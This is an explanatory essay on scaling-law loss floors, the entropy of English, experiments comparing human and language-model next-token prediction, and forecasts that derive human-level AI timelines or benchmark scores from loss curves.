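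I would trust 1.82 more than 1.69, because the early stopping was a plain error. I am much less sure whether 1.82 is better than 1.91. The standard error of 0.03 doesn't resolve this, because it covers only the scatter of the runs, not the choice of fitting method or formula.

### How many floors fit equally well

The usual fitting procedure searches from a few thousand starting points and keeps the single best set of constants, without checking whether a quite different set would fit as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) adds that check. Its method divides the space of possible constants into boxes and works out the best fit that any point in each box could achieve. It discards a box if that fit would be worse than one it has already found, and splits the remaining boxes into smaller ones. It ends with a guarantee of how close its best fit is to the true optimum.

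They applied the method to four real datasets, including runs from Chinchilla and Llama 3. The usual procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. They then looked for other constants that fit each dataset at least as well as the ones the procedure had returned, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. The equally good fits fill continuous regions, and a local search might have missed the extremes, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

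Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, and a better search would narrow it. Mlodozeniec and Frei isolate the rest with an artificial example. They generated ten noisy points from a curve that changes from one power law to another, then fitted a single power law with a floor. They chose the curve so that several different fits would do well. Every fit within 1% of the optimum predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The true curve's loss there, calculated from the constants they give, is about 0.045.

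All the good fits are therefore far too high. The true curve bends and becomes less steep but has no floor. The fitted formula can flatten only by having a floor, so the fit turns the bend into one. Something similar could have happened with real loss curves, in which case part of the published E would reflect a bend in the trend rather than the entropy of text. No one has shown that this happened, but a good fit can't rule it out.

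### Guessing games

Researchers used human guesses to estimate the entropy of English long before they used language models. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a person read a passage and guess each next letter until the guess was right. The number of guesses gives an upper and a lower bound on the entropy. In 1951 he estimated these bounds at about 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character for someone who had seen the previous 100 letters, which is usually summarized as about 1 bit. If all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.8 bits per character.

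In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had players bet on the next character instead of guessing it. A player divides all their money among the 27 possible characters, and the share on the correct one pays 27 to 1. If the player puts a fraction p on the correct character, their money multiplies by 27 × p, so their average surprisal can be calculated directly from how fast the money grows. Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to money growing elevenfold with each character. Like a model's loss, this estimate is an upper bound on the entropy.

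Comparing these figures with a fitted floor takes a conversion:

bits per character = nats per token / (0.693 × characters per token)

In the text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a token averages 4.3 characters. At that ratio, a floor of 1.69 nats per token is 0.57 bits per character, and a floor of 1.91 is 0.64. The Chinchilla text may have a different ratio, and at 4.8 characters per token the 1.69 floor would be 0.51 bits per character. The fitted floors are therefore near the bottom of Shannon's range and about half of Cover and King's estimate. That is roughly what one would expect, since the floors estimate the minimum and Cover and King's figure is an upper bound. The comparison is loose because the human players predicted prose without capitals or punctuation, while the Chinchilla runs used a much more varied collection of text.

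Loss depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit. At their assumed 3 to 4 characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon's estimate. It is well above Chinchilla's predicted loss on its own text, although the newer model is surely stronger. Across collections, children's stories had lower entropy than adult fiction, and poetry had higher entropy.

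Zhong and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the fiction figure, and it might involve a human limit. They model a story as a tree in which the text splits at random positions into at most K parts, and each part splits the same way, down to single tokens. The entropy of such a tree depends only on K. With K set to 4, a common figure for the number of items people can hold in working memory, the entropy is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured 2.56. However, the tree records only where a text divides, not which words fill it, so there is no obvious reason for the two entropies to be equal. If the idea is right, human memory helps determine how unpredictable stories are, but it would not limit the ability of the model predicting them.

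There may be no fixed lower limit on the loss. Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a steady decline, with entropy proportional to one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued indefinitely, the entropy would approach zero. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three already released and one they trained themselves. On web text, the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, though more slowly than Hilberg's rule implies. On poetry, the loss did seem to level off.

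Some of that decline could come from passages the models had memorised, which become easier to predict once there is enough context to identify them. But Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters without using a model and found weak dependence across thousands of characters, so at least part of the decline probably comes from the text itself. A floor fitted to models with a 1,024-token window would then apply only to that window, and models with longer windows could achieve a lower loss.

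At long context, three of the four models had an average uncertainty that closely matched their actual loss. This doesn't show that they have reached the entropy of the text. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is as uncertain as the results warrant, but a better forecaster could still do much better.

### Raising the floor without changing the model

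Kaplan and colleagues separate the lowest reachable loss from a model's ability with a thought experiment in which a string of random tokens follows every passage. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each random token adds at least 10.8 nats, on average, to any model's total loss. If 100 of them follow every 1,000 tokens of prose, they add about 1.08 nats per token of prose.

A model with a loss of 2.5 on the prose now scores 3.58, a better model with a loss of 2.0 scores 3.08, and the floor rises by the same 1.08. Both models predict prose as well as before, and the gap between them is still 0.5 nats, but the improvement from one to the other has shrunk from 20% of the total loss to 14%. With enough noise, even a large gain in ability would be a tiny fraction of the total loss, and the curve would look nearly flat. This is why Kaplan and colleagues considered distance from the noise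 floor more meaningful than total loss, and why forecasters who work with excess loss care so much about the value of E.

Ordinary text contains details that can't be fully predicted from what comes before them, such as phone numbers, surnames and the exact time of a forum post. The lowest loss any model could reach is higher on a collection with more of these details, but that doesn't mean its writers are less able.

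A model whose loss equalled the true entropy of a collection of text would give every continuation exactly the probability it has in that text, including continuations that contain errors. Suppose one writer in five gets the date of a battle wrong, always in the same way, and nothing earlier in the text reveals which writers will. The ideal predictor gives the wrong date a probability of 20%. If it writes by sampling from its own probabilities, it makes the mistake as often as the writers do. If it always picks the most probable date, it is right every time and more reliable than the average writer. Its loss is the same in both cases because its probabilities are the same. The minimum loss limits how much better a model can get at predicting that text, and therefore how much more it can learn from predicting it. How well the model then performs at a task depends on how people use its predictions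 and on any later training.

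## People and models compared at predicting the next word

Human level is hard to locate on the loss curve because no person can assign a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens at every position. Researchers have had to ask people for less information and infer the rest.

### Sixty people guess the next token

In the simplest test, people make a single guess at each token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a website that showed players a random stretch of OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Players entered the token they thought most likely to come next, saw the true one, and then guessed the one after that. The 60 players came from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and from a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses.

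Human players guessing the next word were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had trained on the test pages. Shlegeris and colleagues checked this by comparing three models' accuracy on text from their training collection and on text held back from it. The difference was at most 0.2 percentage points, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result.

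Unfamiliar tokens are a more serious problem. Players had to guess pieces of words as well as whole words, without having studied how the tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were complete words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. This may be because people struggle with fragments. But the filter also removes many rare names, which models predict much better than people do, and it's unclear from the experiment which explanation is right. After peer review prompted this analysis, one author said that the first version had slightly overstated the result. He was no longer sure that people do worse than the smallest GPT-2, but remained confident that they do much worse than a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

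### From paired choices to a perplexity

Loss depends heavily on how much probability a predictor gives the true token when its first guess is wrong, which accuracy does not measure. In a second experiment, 54 people therefore compared pairs of tokens. For each pair, they saw the start of a web page and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). They then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. An answer of 80% meant that they found this candidate four times as likely as the other.

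Such ratios are enough to recover a probability. Write h(x) for the probability that a player would give to token x. These probabilities add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary, so dividing them all by h(true) gives:

1 / h(true) = sum over all tokens x of h(x) / h(true)

In the invented example below, the text reads "the dog chased the", the next word is "cat", and the vocabulary has three words.

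| Candidate | Player's probability | Ratio to "cat" | GPT-2's probability | Ratio divided by GPT-2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| ball | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| car | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The ratios add up to 2, so the player's probability for "cat" is 1/2. With a real vocabulary, the full sum would require about 50,000 comparisons for every position. Importance sampling reduces this to about ten by drawing the candidates from GPT-2. Players then mostly see plausible tokens, which contribute most to the sum. To correct for drawing those tokens more often, the method divides each ratio by GPT-2's probability for the token and averages the results. In this example, GPT-2 draws "cat" and "ball" 40% of the time each and "car" 20%, so the long-run average is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 2, the same as the full sum. When GPT-2 draws the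 true token, the website automatically enters a ratio of 1.

Averages of ten terms can be very noisy, so Shlegeris and colleagues multiply each term by GPT-2's probability for the true token. If a player agreed with GPT-2 about everything, every term would then be exactly 1. With g for GPT-2's probabilities and n for the number of tokens drawn, this gives:

human loss − GPT-2's loss = average over contexts of ln[(1/n) × sum of (g(true) / g(x)) × (h(x) / h(true))]

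Adding GPT-2's known loss gives the human loss, and from that the perplexity.

Players could undermine this method by trying to spot which candidate came from a machine. A player who believed that GPT-2 imitates web text perfectly should answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing about their own predictions. The scoring rule counters this by multiplying the reward or penalty for each answer by GPT-2's probability for the correct token. The best strategy is then to report how likely one token is to come next relative to the other, whatever the player believes about GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues concede that players may not have found this strategy, and some players said the scoring was hard to understand.

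Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that human perplexity is higher than GPT-2 small's. The human estimate stayed above the models' when the researchers repeatedly left out a random half of the players, so a few poor players didn't cause the result. They are cautious about the size of the gap because the method has errors in both directions.

With about ten draws per context, the method usually misses rare candidates that would have added very large terms to the estimate, so the human loss looks too low. In a test on language models whose true loss was known, the estimate could be 0.5 bits too low even with about 40 draws. This error makes people look better at prediction than they are, so correcting it would strengthen the conclusion.

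Human loss looks too high when players are poorly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities don't match how often they are right. The coarse answer scale also inflates it. If GPT-2 gives the true token 90% and the other candidate 0.1%, a player with the same beliefs would want to answer 99.9% but can choose at most 99%, which makes the term about 9 instead of 1. Shlegeris and colleagues gave the models the same 11 options to make the comparison fairer, but that can't correct for players' poor calibration. The method also assumes that all players would give the same probabilities, and it used only 120 contexts. Counting only the 84 contexts where the true token was a whole word didn't change the ranking.

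Older evidence also suggests that humans have a high loss. Cover and King's 1978 experiment with gamblers gave 1.3 bits per character. At 4.3 characters per token, that is about 3.9 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 48. GPT-Neo-125M had a lower perplexity, about 29, on held-out text from its training collection. The texts differ, so this comparison is only a rough check.

### A crowd that matched GPT-2

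In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues had 300 people guess the words of a transcribed 30-minute podcast, with 50 people assigned to each of six segments. The average person guessed 28% of the words correctly, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Always guessing "the", the most common word, would have been right 6% of the time.

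The 28% is the average score of individuals, though Shlegeris and colleagues describe it as the score of an ensemble of 50 people. Goldstein and colleagues also compared GPT-2's top guess with the crowd's most common guess. Both were right on 27.6% of words, only the crowd on 9.2%, and only GPT-2 on 8.4%. In total, the crowd was right on 36.8% of words and GPT-2 on 36.0%, which is practically a tie.

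GPT-2 had therefore passed the average participant but not the combined vote of 50 participants. The setup favoured GPT-2, which could use up to 1,024 previous tokens, while people saw ten words and had to remember the earlier part of the story. The smaller gap is consistent with the whole-word result on web text, and suggests that much of the models' lead on web text comes from predicting word fragments, names and formatting.

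### The human perplexity of 12

A much lower estimate of human perplexity, 12, has circulated alongside 20.5 for GPT-3, which would put people well ahead. The estimate of 12 comes from Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), who note in *Estimation of Gap Between Current Language Models and Human Performance* that it is difficult to give a value for human perplexity.

Shen and colleagues estimated a perplexity for people from ratings of sentences, without having anyone predict words. As Shlegeris and colleagues explain, people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human), and each source's score was its number of 3s divided by its number of 0s. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve relating this score to perplexity for the language models they had, the best of which was a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. They then extended the curve far beyond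 those models to get the figure for people.

The number is unreliable because a cubic curve can take almost any value outside the range of its data. It also depends on the doubtful assumption that a system that writes as convincingly as a person predicts the next word as well as a person. GPT-2 small wrote much worse than people and still seems to have predicted better. The two perplexities also come from different collections of text, although Shlegeris and colleagues think this matters little.

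OpenAI once gave an even lower human perplexity, about 1 to 2, on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. It cited no source for the figure, and the test is too specialised to show how well people predict ordinary web text.

### Whether the contest is fair

The web-text players had practised for a few hours at most, whereas the champions against whom people judge a Go program superhuman have trained for years. The players also had to read a screen and make a conscious choice, while the model received tokens directly. Some critics argue that the brain predicts language constantly and unconsciously, so people may be much better predictors than their deliberate guesses suggest.

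Defenders of the comparison reply that a calculator is better than people at arithmetic even though it doesn't have to read the numbers off a page. This is a good reply if the question is what machines can do, but it doesn't show how well a person could predict after years of practice. Nobody has tried practicing for that long. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

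Reading speed gives some evidence about unconscious prediction, because people read words faster when they expect them. Researchers use a language model to calculate each word's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word is in its context, and test how much it helps explain reading times. If readers' unconscious predictions were as accurate as a strong model's, stronger models should explain reading times better than weaker ones.

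As language models train, their next-word predictions explain human reading times better at first, then worse. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) compared eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at different stages of training with 181 people reading stories and ten people reading newspaper editorials. Most models fitted the reading times best after about two billion training tokens, less than 1% of the full run. After that, they kept getting better at predicting the text but worse at explaining the reading times. By the end of training, larger models fitted worse than smaller ones. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that GPT-2 small explained reading times better than either simple word-sequence statistics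 or the more powerful GPT-J and GPT-3.

Reading times also depend on memory, eye movements and word length, so the model that fits them best may not have the same loss as a reader. But these results give little support to the idea that people unconsciously predict words as well as large models do.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the models' lead mainly to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, and models forget much less of what they read. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict Tupelo, but many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. Models also recall earlier text almost perfectly. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, and people do not.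 Oh and Linzen note that most of the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

More recent papers mostly assume that models predict better than people, or test something slightly different. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), which repeats Shannon's guessing game in Ukrainian, treats it as established that transformers predict significantly better than people. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), 13 people tried to predict whole clauses from stories. With one attempt at each, ChatGPT correctly predicted eight clauses that none of the six or seven people who tried them got right. But the test seems to have included only clauses that ChatGPT had already got right, and ChatGPT may have memorised the stories.

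Larger models are also better at predicting which words people will give when asked to continue a sentence. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers included "hive", "swarm" and "wasp". Among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones generally ranked such answers in an order closer to people's. But even the best model spread its probability too widely, giving only about 25% to words that 75% of people had chosen. In contrast to the trend on this task, models' predictions move further from the expectations reflected in people's reading times as the models grow.

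### Better at predicting, worse at writing

The experiments suggest that models passed typical people at next-token prediction around 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. The date is approximate, given the doubts about the smallest GPT-2 and the tie with the podcast crowd. Kaplan and colleagues' loss curves cover this range and have no lasting bend there. In 2019, models still wrote much worse than people. GPT-4 reached human level on many professional exams four years later, after loss had fallen much further.

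Models reach human-level loss on next-word prediction much earlier on the scaling curve than human-level ability at writing and exams. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones. Predictors gain from noticing spelling habits, page layouts and favourite phrases, which don't make a text more coherent. Loss also counts every token equally, so a model may predict almost every word of a real novel well but ruin its own story by having a character who died in chapter two walk into a room in chapter nine.

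Some critics would therefore define human-level language modelling by whole texts, and say that a model reaches it when judges can't tell its articles from human ones. This is closer to what people want from a model, but the choice of test would itself create a ceiling at human level. People are by definition perfect at producing exactly the kind of text that people produce, so no machine could ever exceed them at it.

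### Yudkowsky's list of primes

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that the prediction task itself does not limit a model to human intelligence. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor given 8,633 has to factor it to know that 89 comes next. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method on ordinary computers could factor the product in a reasonable time.

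The asymmetry exists because the result appears on the page before the numbers that produced it. Yudkowsky gives less artificial examples too. The results section of a scientific paper reports what nature did, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model has to predict each word in a single pass through its network. Predicting someone's mistakes can also take more understanding than making them. He thinks a system that predicted all this well could still play the part of an ordinary person, despite being more capable than one.

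He was arguing against the claim that imitating human text can't make a system smarter than the people who wrote it, not predicting that GPT models would learn to factor huge numbers. His main critics agree that this claim fails, but they dispute how much follows from that. One of them imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play is extremely hard because it would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of the time has achieved nothing remarkable. Similarly, the fact that a task has no upper limit on skill doesn't show how far training will take a network with limited resources.

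A predictor that can't factor loses about 2.3 nats on each digit of the first prime, because it must guess among ten digits. If such digits made up one token in a billion, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about two billionths of a nat. Training would almost certainly produce easier improvements first, such as learning more names and facts. Oh and Linzen's account of the models' lead suggests that this is largely what happened, since better memory can take a model past human loss without better reasoning.

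Another reply is that a model may do its most useful thinking by copying human reasoning. To work out how a news story will end, a model could predict the outcome directly, using patterns that no person has noticed, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning through the story step by step, and reach a conclusion that way. If the written reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people already use. The critic who made this point accepts that a nearly perfect predictor would not need to copy them, but expects AI to transform the world well before any model gets that close. Until then, a model that depends on human reasoning steps could keep lowering its loss by learning more facts and habits of style, while its reasoning stayed close to that of the people it learned from.

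## Forecasts that read human-level ability off a loss curve

Human prediction loss is a poor guide to ability, so forecasters who use the loss curve need another way to mark human level on it. Some calculate how long a model's text could pass for a person's. Others plot test scores against loss and extend the trend.

### How long a model can pass as a person

In 2021 the forecaster Matthew Barnett extended a trend in models' perplexity until it met estimates of human perplexity. He later noticed that he had mistakenly treated the entropy of text as roughly human level, when under the Chinchilla formula a model reaches that entropy only with infinite compute. Barnett (2023), in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, looked instead for a loss, slightly above this entropy, at which a model could do an important task, such as writing scientific papers, as well as a person. Epoch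 AI developed the idea as the Direct Approach.

The method imagines a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. At each token, the judge divides the probability that a person would write it by the probability that the model would, and multiplies the odds of a human author by the result. Take the stories in which a visitor asks for tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, and the model that gives tea 95%. Each coffee multiplies the odds of a human author by 0.30/0.05, or 6. Each tea multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. In stories by people, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by:

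0.3 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.32 nats per story

This is exactly the model's excess loss on that word. A judge who starts at even odds needs about 14 such stories to reach 100 to 1, because ln(100) is 4.6. For ordinary text, if the fitted floor equals the entropy rate:

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) / excess loss

Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.16 nats with the 2024 constants, so an ideal judge would reach odds of 100 to 1 that a text was the model's after about 29 tokens, or a sentence or two. For the judge to need a whole 10,000-token paper to reach those odds, the excess loss would have to be about 0.0005 nats, some 350 times smaller. These lengths are averages. The odds rise overall but fluctuate from token to token, so the judge would identify some texts much sooner than others.

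The formula is also approximate, because loss measures how fast evidence builds up in text that people wrote, while the judge may be reading text that the model wrote. In the tea example, evidence builds up at only 0.20 nats per story when the model writes the story. The two rates get closer as the model approaches the human distribution, so the approximation matters less for very good models.

No real judge knows these probabilities. Barnett therefore multiplies the ideal judge's reading length by a slowdown factor, which he proposes to measure by experiment. Until then, he suggests inferring the factor from impressions of an existing model. A forecaster who thinks Chinchilla can reason reliably over the length of a tweet, but not of a short blog post, would choose a factor of at least 10 but less than 50. The forecaster then extends the curve to the length of a scientific manuscript to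 estimate the compute needed. Barnett reached a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms this way, and a hard upper bound of about 10^40. He also wrote that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

### Passing as human and being as good as one

Inferring ability from loss depends on the principle that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's papers had flaws that human experts' papers lack, a judge could use the flaws to tell them apart. But a competent model may still be distinguishable from humans. A program that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would be easy to identify as a machine, and a judge could also pick out a model that wrote sound papers in an odd style. Barnett therefore regards his figure as an upper bound on the compute needed, since developers may find easier ways to build a competent system than copying people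 almost perfectly.

The principle is much weaker with a realistic judge. An ideal judge notices every flaw, but a judge who needs 50 times as much text misses most of the evidence, which could include signs of bad science. The slowdown factor therefore reduces the compute estimate partly because it sets a lower standard for the model.

The required precision is also far beyond what anyone can measure. The 2024 estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about 65 times the excess loss that a 10,000-token paper allows. If the fitted floor is 0.01 nats above the true entropy rate, because of a short context window or something the network can't compute, an ideal judge would reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 460 tokens, however much compute the developer used. The Chinchilla formula also describes mostly web text. One commenter on Barnett's proposal pointed out that developers may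 already have used nearly all scientific papers, so further training could lower the average loss without improving a model's science.

The lowest possible excess loss is zero, which means perfect imitation of the people who wrote the text. No loss value corresponds to doing science better than they do, so the method can't give a date or a compute budget for superhuman ability. This limitation isn't evidence of a ceiling on ability, because a superhuman system would write differently from people, and its loss on their text might well be worse than a good imitator's.

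### Two hundred years of world GDP

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) treats peer review as a test of whether a machine can pass for a scientist. It uses this method to estimate the cost of passing by enlarging GPT-4 and changing nothing else.

Liu first estimated the slowdown factor from an online game called "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading, by his count, 30 to 50 tokens, which works out to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The Chinchilla formula gives GPT-4 an excess loss of 0.14, so the players were about 5 to 14 times slower than an ideal judge, and he settled on 10. This figure is rough because the game used several different bots and let players ask questions, which the judge in the theory can't do.

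At odds of 10 to 1, GPT-4's text should then pass as human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times as many. Excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.154, so halving the loss, which doubles the length, takes about 100 times the compute. Making the text 27 times as long takes about two billion times the compute. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu arrived at $2 × 10^16, about 200 years of world GDP. He concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

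The conclusion is more robust than the price, because the small exponent turns any uncertainty in the inputs into a larger uncertainty in the price. The table changes two of those inputs. It uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' correction of the Chinchilla fit, which came out a few months after Liu's essay, and a slowdown factor of 53, the median from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. All the prices assume Liu's cost per unit of compute.

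| Assumptions | Compute (FLOP) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Liu's | 4 × 10^34 | 200 years of world GDP |
| 2024 Chinchilla constants | 2 × 10^32 | About one year of world GDP |
| Judge 53 times slower than ideal | 8 × 10^29 | About $400 billion |
| Both changes | 2 × 10^28 | About $8 billion |

Two reasonable changes lower the price by a factor of more than two million. The true cost of GPT-4 matters much less, since using Epoch AI's estimate of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 would only multiply each price by about six.

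Machine-written papers have passed some peer review, though no one has trained a model on Liu's scale. Even if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, Liu's estimate is about 200 million times larger. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the company Sakana AI. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers generated by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one got reviews good enough for acceptance (Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand). The workshop was an easy version of the test, because workshops accept more papers than main conferences do and Sakana's staff chose which papers to send. The reviewers judged only whether the work was good enough, which is a much easier standard to meet than being indistinguishable from human work. The system also used scaffolding and models with extensive post-training.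 The result fits Liu's conclusion about scaled-up GPTs and shows how loose an upper bound his compute estimate was.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the same method to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, which it defines as AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It compares the required compute with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Another staff poll put the required length of the text at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. With Liu's exponent, that range alone covers about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI also shrinks the distance above 10^25 FLOP to 5/7 of its size on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30.

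The model's median date was 2036 when Epoch AI released it in May 2023. Later revisions, including faster assumed growth in spending, moved the median to 2029. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) varied the slowdown factor and the required length, and found that plausible changes could push the median a few decades later. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of the inputs with estimates from the XPT, a forecasting tournament. The model then gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with superforecasters' inputs and 65% with experts' inputs. When a follow-up survey asked for the probability directly, superforecasters gave 3.75% and experts gave 16%. The forecasters evidently either didn't believe that enough compute for near-perfect imitation would lead to transformative AI, or hadn't thought through what their own inputs implied.

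### Test scores plotted against loss

Another method measures ability with tests and uses the loss only to predict the scores. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, did this for the eight models in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, with tests in 11 categories including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He plotted scores against loss rather than model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which made the small ones unusually good for their size and would have distorted the trend. He then used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much compute each lower loss would take.

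Forecasting ability from loss assumes that two models with the same loss get about the same scores, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden accepted this assumption because lower loss had been an excellent predictor of test performance. He rescaled every score so that random guessing was 0 and the best possible performance was 1, then fitted S-shaped curves between those values.

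He estimated that near-maximum scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and more likely five or six. At 2020 prices, that compute would have cost about $1 billion at the low end and $100 billion to $1 trillion at the high end, without accounting for better algorithms and cheaper chips. He thought such a model could probably automate tasks like customer service and routine research assistance, but not most of the economy.

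Finnveden first checked his extrapolation in 2022 against Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, he reported that its average score was right on the trend. PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on the trend for common-sense reasoning and reading. It scored below the trend on question answering, sentence completion and working out what pronouns refer to. He warned against giving the average much weight because the mix of tests was arbitrary. PaLM also benefited from two years of better methods, so matching the old trend was slightly disappointing.

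GPT-4 was also on trend, on average, across the four of these tests for which OpenAI published scores. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions and worse on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading that involves arithmetic. With about 65 times GPT-3's compute, it scored about 95% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 96% on the science questions. On those two tests at least, near-maximum scores took less additional compute than the three orders of magnitude in Finnveden's optimistic case. The Chinchilla recipe explains part of the difference, but how much is hard to calculate because Chinchilla's losses aren't comparable with the ones Finnveden used.

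These forecasts were quite accurate, but they can't show whether ability levels off near human level. Where a human score was available, Finnveden set the curve's maximum about 5% above it, so the curve had to flatten near human performance whatever the models could do. None of the tests stretches the limits of human ability, and he acknowledged that no score on them would be direct evidence of superhuman performance.

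### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Two of Finnveden's categories, arithmetic and unscrambling letters, didn't fit the pattern. Scores barely improved across the smaller models, then rose very quickly with larger ones. He thought this was because the tasks were narrow, so a model that learned the trick could apply it to nearly every question.

Averages can hide such jumps or exaggerate them. OpenAI's own average across tests accelerated sharply at the end, partly because ten of the tests were arithmetic, more than in any other category. The acceleration was much less pronounced when Finnveden gave each category equal weight. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which used more models and tests, also found a fairly smooth S-curve in overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. It covered 36 model sizes across five orders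 of magnitude of compute.

Performance on individual tasks improves less predictably. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved abruptly.

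Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average loss per answer token (nats) | Chance of a fully correct answer |
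|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss falls steadily from the first row, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two marking schemes, one of which is all-or-nothing like this one. When they gave partial credit, the arithmetic curves became smooth. They also produced artificial emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

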